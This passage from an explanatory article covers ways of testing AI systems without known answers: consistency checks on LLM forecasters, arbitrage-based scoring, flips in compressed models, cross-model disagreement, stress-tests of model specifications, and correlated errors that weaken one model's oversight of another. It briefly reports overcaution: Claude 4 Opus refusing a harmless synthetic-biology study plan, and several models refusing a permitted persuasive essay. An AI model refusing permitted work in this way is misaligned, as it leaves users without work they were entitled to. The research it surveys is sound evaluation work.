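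Comparison still has a supporting role. A kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the checkers compared the statement in Alpöge's files with the original hypothesis and found that they matched. The kernel could also contain a bug, as earlier versions of Lean had, so the Lean community ran several independent checkers, some of them in different programming languages, which is differential testing. Hindustan Times says that different versions are unlikely to share a bug, but Knight and Leveson found this kind of assumption unsafe. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, provide much stronger evidence than agreement alone because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

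Chess has an oracle for positions with up to seven pieces, because computers have already worked out the result of perfect play and stored it in tables. The random boards in the rotation test had eight pieces, one too many for these tables. A tester who repeated the experiment with seven or fewer could look up every answer and measure how many of Leela's errors the consistency checks miss.

Nothing like this exists for bail. Waiting often doesn't give the answer either, because if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

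## Consistency checks on AI forecasters (2023–2026)

Unlike bail decisions, forecasts can usually be compared with the right answer eventually, but often too late to help. A city that must decide this year whether to build a sea wall can't wait until 2050 to find out whether an AI system's sea-level forecast was accurate. But it can check immediately whether the system's forecasts obey the laws of probability. If the system gives a 30% chance that the sea will rise by at least half a metre and a 40% chance that it will rise by at least a metre, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because any rise of at least a metre is also a rise of at least half a metre.

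A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the best possible estimate. Measuring accuracy therefore takes many forecasts. Testers can collect them quickly by asking about past events, but a language model may have been trained on text that reports the outcomes. Some kinds of event also have too little history to test on, as pandemics did before 2020.

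### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Besides their chess and legal experiments, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 380 sets of related questions about the future. They asked each question three times and took the median answer. They scored every violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Check | Example | Sets | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
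|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035? Will half or fewer be women? | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings of a question about a US–China conflict | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | What will the men's 100-metre record be in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040? | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Will a party win the US presidency, the popular vote, and each one if it wins the other? | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

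The monotonicity check relies on the fact that a sprint record can only fall. Bayes' rule relies on there being two ways to calculate the chance that two events both happen:

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(B) × P(A if B).

For example, suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, and an 80% chance of also winning the popular vote if it does. The chance of both is then 40%. If the model also gives the party a 45% chance of winning the popular vote, and a 70% chance of winning the presidency if it does, the chance of both is 31.5%, so the four answers can't all be right.

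GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule, where the difference was only five sets of questions. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the high failure rates on the Bayes' rule check are partly due to its scoring. Its score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as a strong violation. On the negation check, the sum of the two forecasts has to differ from 100% by more than 20 points.

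Many of GPT-3.5's worst negation failures came from overlooking the word "not", or from reasoning correctly and then giving the probability of the opposite event, errors that have little to do with forecasting.

To see how much of the inconsistency was due to chance, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same question four times instead of four paraphrases of it. Strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%, so randomness accounted for roughly a fifth of the original violations. Both models also tended to answer in multiples of 5%, but this rounding was far too small to explain the results.

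### Telling a model to be consistent

Fluri and colleagues then tried to fix the negation failures by changing the prompt. They told the model to write the opposite question first, consider both questions together, and make sure the two probabilities added up to 100%.

| Strong violations | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
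| GPT-3.5 Turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

Both models became more consistent on negation but less consistent on paraphrases. On Bayes' rule, one model improved and the other got worse. Some of these side effects may be due to chance. GPT-4 had only five more paraphrase violations, and when the researchers repeated the experiment at a higher temperature, its paraphrase violations fell instead. It's safer to conclude that the negation prompt did not reliably improve consistency on the other checks than that it reduced it.

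A second prompt told the models to reduce each question to a short standard version and answer that. This should have helped with paraphrases, but it produced no clear improvement, partly because the models didn't always reduce the paraphrases to the same standard question.

These results matter because a developer can correct a model on only a limited list of checks. If the corrections don't carry over to other checks, a good score on the list is weak evidence about the model's other forecasts. The negation prompt also weakens the negation check, because a model that follows it can pass by giving any probability for an event and subtracting that number from 100% to get the probability of the negation.

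### Betting against the forecaster

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each check, so scores on different checks weren't comparable. Their negation score measures only how far the probabilities given to an event and its negation are from summing to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% therefore get the same score as forecasts of 89% and 1%, although the second contradiction is arguably much worse.

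Two of the three researchers returned to the problem with a larger team in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024), which measures each inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the forecast probability. If the forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can sell the bookmaker a ticket on each party for $1.20 in total. At most one ticket pays out, so the bettor owes at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. A guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices is called *arbitrage*.

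If the bookmaker never changed the prices, the bettor could repeat this trade forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. The metric therefore assumes a bookmaker whose price moves as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a question from q to p earns

- ln p − ln q if the answer turns out to be yes, and
- ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it turns out to be no.

Moving the price towards the correct answer earns money, and moving it away loses money.

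For the negation check, let a be the forecast that an event will happen and b the forecast that it won't. The bettor moves these prices to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p. If the event happens, the first question resolves yes and the second no, so the total profit is

(ln p − ln a) + (ln p − ln(1 − b)) = 2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)).

If it doesn't happen, the profit is

2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b).

Raising p increases the profit in the first case and reduces it in the second. The bettor can only count on the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

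p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b),

and putting this p back into either expression gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a and b add up to 1, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, so V is 0. Here are the two pairs of forecasts that the older score treats alike:

| | 50% and 60% | 89% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the forecasts | 110% | 90% |
| √(a(1 − b)) | 0.447 | 0.939 |
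| √((1 − a)b) | 0.548 | 0.033 |
| Consistent prices for the bettor | 45% and 55% | 97% and 3% |
| Guaranteed profit | 0.010 | 0.057 |

The probabilities in each pair add up to a total that is 10 points off 100%, but the second pair is worth more than five times as much to the bettor. In the first pair, the two answers put the chance of the event at 50% and 40%. In the second, they put the chance that it won't happen at 11% and 1%. If the event is a dam surviving the winter, one answer in the second pair makes the risk of failure eleven times as high as the other does.

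Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. Small contradictions pass because a shift from 48% to 50% between two runs does not justify rejecting a model.

They also use a second, statistical metric, based on a hypothetical good forecaster that simulates the future 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite won't add up to exactly 100%, because each comes from a different set of simulations. A pair of forecasts fails if its sum differs from 100% by more than this forecaster's plausibly would, at a 99% confidence level. For example, forecasts of 50% and 59% just pass, while 50% and 60% fail.

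### Ten checks and thousands of questions

The study has ten checks. In the table, A, B and C are events such as "the bill passes" and "the president signs it".

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in both wordings |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
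| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers that couldn't have been in the models' training data. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. They wrote others from news articles from July and August of that year, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

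News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them tends to be yes. To balance this, the researchers had GPT-4o change details in the questions. For example, a question about whether Tesla would upgrade the software in 1.5 million cars in China became one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. This produced 2,621 questions, and the researchers used 1,000 of them to measure accuracy.

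GPT-4o also combined questions into sets for the ten checks. It scored possible combinations for relevance, because a forecast conditional on an unrelated event, such as SpaceX's future value if Sri Lanka grows more rice, is rarely useful. A further step rejected sets with faulty logic. For example, "At least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion people by 2050", because the world's future population is unknown. Without this step, a forecaster could fail the consequence check for reasonably giving the second statement a lower probability than the first.

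Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, with each question in a separate prompt. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 65% of the and-or checks on the questions from forecasting sites.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. If pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

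Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news | Statistical, forecasting sites | Statistical, news |
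|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
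| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks did well in all four columns. Negation, the simplest check, looked useful on only one of the two question sets. The result for expected evidence rose from 0.20 to 0.77 on the same questions when only the metric changed.

These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters. The paper lists 15, but the analysis left out any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. Several of the forecasters shared a model and differed only in their prompts. Even with 14 unrelated forecasters, a correlation beyond ±0.53 would turn up by chance about one time in 20, and the table has 40 correlations for individual checks. The −0.36 for negation could easily be chance. The result for the conditional checks is much harder to attribute to chance, though the two sets of questions don't independently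 confirm it because the forecasters were the same.

Better models may also simply be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations for the combined arbitrage scores were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, and with so few forecasters the difference means little. The conditional check outperformed MMLU by a wider margin. A model with more recent training data also has an advantage on current events, which improves its Brier score without making it more logical.

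A company choosing between forecasters could reasonably use the conditional checks as one piece of evidence. But a correlation across forecasters doesn't show which of a forecaster's answers to distrust.

### Answering 50% to everything

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by giving every event a 50% chance. Its answers to a question and to the opposite question add up to 100%, and its answers to two paraphrases always match. It also passes the expected evidence check, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

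The forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because P(A) × P(B if A) is 0.25, while its forecast that both events happen is 0.5. The guaranteed profit from this inconsistency is about 0.069, almost seven times the threshold for failure. The forecaster fails the double conditional check for the same reason (0.125 against 0.5), and the "but" check because one forecast should equal the sum of two others, and all three are 0.5.

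On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails also have the three highest correlations on the arbitrage metric. This may be because a forecaster can do well on negation by keeping its answers close to 50%, even if it knows nothing, but those answers don't multiply correctly. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where the "but" check had a correlation of only 0.20.

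### Making forecasts consistent after the fact

The arbitrage calculation also produces corrected forecasts, which are the prices the bettor moves the market to. For forecasts of 50% on a question and 60% on its opposite, the corrected forecasts are about 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to use these corrections. It takes a question, generates a related one, such as its opposite, and gets a model's forecasts for both. It then returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

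This correction doesn't make the system perfectly consistent. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines the first two answers and returns about 55% for the original question. For the paraphrase, it combines the second and third and returns about 65%. Repeating the correction narrows the gap, but the cost rises quickly. One round with all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

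The researchers therefore tried only a few checks, with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. These are the results on news questions after four rounds, with the share of checks failed and the Brier score:

| Checks used for the correction | Negation | Paraphrase | And | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 20% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
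| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

The system became more consistent on the checks it used to correct its forecasts. Correcting for negation reduced failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%, but it more than tripled failures on the "and" check and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrases or expected evidence improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because combining several answers cancels out some random error. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or make forecasts more consistent on other checks.

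This may seem surprising, because a consistent pair of forecasts always beats an inconsistent one in one sense. Take 50% and 60% again, and subtract 5 points from each to get 45% and 55%:

| | Squared errors before | Squared errors after |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The total squared error falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. If the sum of the two forecasts differs from 1 by d, adjusting both equally so that they sum to 1 lowers the total by d²/2. But this guarantee applies only to the total. If the event happens, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, so the correction can make that answer worse. For example, if a model handles questions containing "not" badly,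 the correction mixes a bad forecast into a good one.

### As good as the professionals

When Paleka and colleagues did their study, other researchers had only recently begun to report AI forecasters that rivalled people. Two years later, the best AI forecasters are about as good as skilled professionals. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

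Other results agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

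People can therefore no longer find an AI system's mistakes just by asking a better forecaster, so consistency checks are more useful. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but sometimes still misapply probability.

Forecasts can be good on average and still contradict each other. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a complete set of alternative outcomes, and a series of increasingly broad versions, such as winning an election by at least 5% and by at least 1%.

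The average squared gap between 100% and the sum of the forecasts for an event and its opposite was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points, though a few large contradictions can dominate an average of squares. For complete sets of three or more outcomes, the corresponding gap was about 47 points. Some of that gap could come from faulty questions, since the probabilities don't have to add up to 100% if outcomes overlap or one is missing, although the researchers did check the sets. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

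Yuan and colleagues also compared ways of removing the contradictions:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Having an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |

The first two methods both removed every violation, but one made the forecasts more accurate and the other made them less accurate. Averaging ten runs left more than half of the inconsistency but improved accuracy the most of the three. A model the researchers trained for the task improved accuracy even more, by 9.3%. So even perfect consistency is poor evidence of accuracy when a method imposes it after the forecasts are made.

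Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on consistency, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because the paper tested consistency differently. Its checks compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes of a single event, and a model that considers those outcomes together can easily make its probabilities consistent. Yuan and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately, so the model couldn't see its other answers. Asking separately is a better test of whether a model's forecasts come from one coherent picture of the world.

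### Checking the newest models against known probabilities

People can learn whether a real event happened, but never what its correct probability was. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoided this problem by giving seven current models small invented cases for which a computer could calculate the exact answer.

For example, a model reads the track record of a news source and has to judge whether one of its reports is true. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the report is true if so, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is careless. Together these imply

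0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

If the same model, in a separate prompt, gives the report a 65% chance of being true, its answers are inconsistent. This check applies the expected evidence rule again, but the model must first infer from the records how careful the source is.

Potash measured the gaps in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some cases used three different wordings, which made it possible to separate contradictions that persisted from those that came and went with the wording. The columns use different kinds of average or different cases, so it's best to compare the models within each column:

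| Model | Average inconsistency | Persistent inconsistency | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most consistent models gave probabilities that were inconsistent by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. They did worse when the evidence was in words such as "usually" and the answer depended on several linked claims.

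GLM and Gemini had the same average inconsistency, but GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove many of them. Asking again wouldn't remove Gemini's contradictions, because they remained when the wording changed.

Within every model, the cases with larger contradictions also tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Still, a user can treat a large contradiction as a reason to distrust a particular answer, which the correlations across forecasters couldn't show. When Gemini's two answers conflicted, the direct answer was usually the less accurate one, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the answer calculated from the parts was further off on average.

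Consistency checks missed much of the error even in the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency. Some of that error was unavoidable, because no reader can tell exactly which probability the writer of a case meant by "usually". The averages also come from only 90 cases, none of which was a forecast about the real world.

### Questions that resolve in 2028

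Paleka and colleagues also published a test for forecasts made several years ahead. In October 2024 they generated 900 questions with answers due by or during 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 1, 2028. They turned these into 3,000 consistency checks, 300 for each of the ten rules.

Paleka and colleagues ran one forecaster, GPT-4o, as a baseline. It failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks. Accidentally training a model on these questions won't give it the answers, because nobody knew them when the researchers wrote the questions. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, so they suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

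The reported correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within a few months. It is still unknown whether the same checks predict accuracy over three years. Researchers could find out by giving several forecasters the 2028 questions now, storing the answers, and calculating Brier scores once the questions resolve.

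## What agreement and disagreement between language models show (2023–2026)

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong if all its answers share the same mistake. Another model may not have learned that mistake, so comparing several models' answers can expose errors that consistency checks miss. If each question has only one correct answer, the bound from differential testing still applies, so two models' error rates add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree.

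### Copies, siblings and rivals

A tester can compare a model with its compressed copy. Companies compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. They usually justify this by showing that the model's benchmark score hardly changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that many answers can flip between right and wrong while the score stays about the same.

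Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, analysed 1,707 published comparisons and found that the typical share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

In one experiment, two compressed copies of the same small model answered 1,000 arithmetic problems. They scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first copy and 8.5% only in the second. These flips also determine how many questions a tester needs. To show that two accuracies are within m of each other, when a fraction p of the questions flip, the tester needs about

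n = 6.18p / m²

questions. (This gives an 80% chance of success if the true accuracies are equal.) With p = 0.177 and m = 0.02, n is about 2,730, nearly three times as many as the experiment used.

Counting flips requires knowing the correct answers, and it misses a change from one wrong answer to another. Comparing the two models' answers directly avoids both problems. With either method, the tester should use the same software to extract the answers from both models' text. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer, the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

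Comparing two models from the same company can expose a fault in a component that only one of them has. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request to write a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, attribute refusals like this to a safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus but not to Claude 4 Sonnet.

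Models from different developers can also check each other's answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how surprising each word was. In their example, Llama 3 8B said that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability, which suggested an error. (The correct year is 1941.)

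If the second model gives the T words of an answer the probabilities p₁ to p_T, its surprise is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ).

For a one-word answer this is 1/p, so a probability of 0.9 gives about 1.1 and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. On trivia questions, though, the model's own uncertainty often worked as well or better. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

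### When nobody has to be wrong

If two models give different years for the same event, at least one is wrong. The bound doesn't apply to questions of taste or to many questions of value. For example, if two models write different wedding speeches, probably neither is wrong. But disagreement about values can still reveal a fault in the instructions the models were trained to follow.

AI companies describe how their models should behave in documents called *specifications*. OpenAI's specification, for example, says that a model should assume the user has good intentions and should also avoid causing harm. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests where such principles conflict.

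"Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, along with versions in which the user already favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. In one, the user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats.

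Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered each scenario. For each one, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and placed every answer on it. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value. A score of 1.5 or more counted as high. For example, the standard deviation is 1.5 if six models score 5 and the other six score 2.

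To see whether disagreement pointed to faults in the specification, the researchers took five OpenAI models and asked three judge models whether each answer complied with OpenAI's document. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios:

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the five |
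|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of a fault in the document. If five models respond very differently and every response breaks a rule, there may be no response that satisfies all the rules. In a separate sample sorted by disagreement, every response broke a rule in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

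The 82.1% is weaker evidence because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one than five similar answers, even if the specification is clear. A failure by one model may also be due to a flaw in that model rather than in the specification. High disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to read a scenario, but most of the high-disagreement scenarios don't contain a demonstrated contradiction.

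Counting failures also misses some gaps in the specification. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer because the specification had no rule on which kind of refusal was better.

The judges also had trouble applying the document, and any two of them agreed on about 70% of answers. In one case, a model wrote a home science course that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had requested. OpenAI's o3 found nothing false in it, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate.

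Models can also agree on a response that violates the specification, and a tester who looks only at disagreements would miss it. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the specification's rule about presenting views from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

### Measuring shared mistakes

On factual questions, agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the models rarely make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the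 other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

Models can easily share wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both chose the right answer would appear to share an error.

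The measure also ignores how often two models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that includes this. It compares the observed agreement c_obs with the agreement c_exp that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For questions with m options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

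c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but it also works with plain answers.)

Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
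|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | D | B | C | A | C |
| Model 1 | B | D | A | C | A | D | B | A | D | B |
| Model 2 | B | D | A | C | A | D | C | C | D | B |

Each model gets seven right, and they agree on eight. Unrelated models would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52 of the questions, so

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means they give identical answers. If the models had chosen different wrong options on questions 9 and 10, they would have agreed on six questions, and κ would have been 0.17. An older measure that records only whether each answer is right gives 0.52 in both cases.

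Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ tended to be higher in the more accurate groups. This matters when one model grades another, because a judge tends to mark as correct the mistakes it would make itself. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

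*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some of this correlation may come from the models being right about the same uncertainty. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, the errors of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1. For an event with a 30% chance, both would forecast 30%, and both would be off by 70 points if it occurred.

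### Why models err alike

Models learn from much of the same text, so they can all learn the same popular misconception. Many also share an *architecture*, the arrangement of a network's layers. Developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on mistakes along with skills.

Kim and colleagues tested some of these explanations with a regression. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. On the smaller one, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often when both were wrong. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the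 researchers knew of no public link between them.

A regression like this can't show which factor causes the shared errors. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer, partly to exclude models trained on each other's outputs, and the trend remained. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A few models with a very different architecture didn't seem to add much variety. Shared training data is still a plausible cause, but these comparisons don't isolate it.

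Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested another possible cause by training three small models further with reinforcement learning. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, which makes this kind of training an unlikely explanation by itself. However, the models' accuracy hardly changed, so the training was milder than what the large companies do.

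Models from the same family don't always make more similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that few people know exactly, and their errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them. Across four datasets, the errors of different models had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the same model asked twice, so asking a second model was still more informative than asking the same model again.

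Hossain and colleagues also provide evidence that strong models tend to make the same mistakes. They had language models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was 0.07.

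### Many programs from one specification

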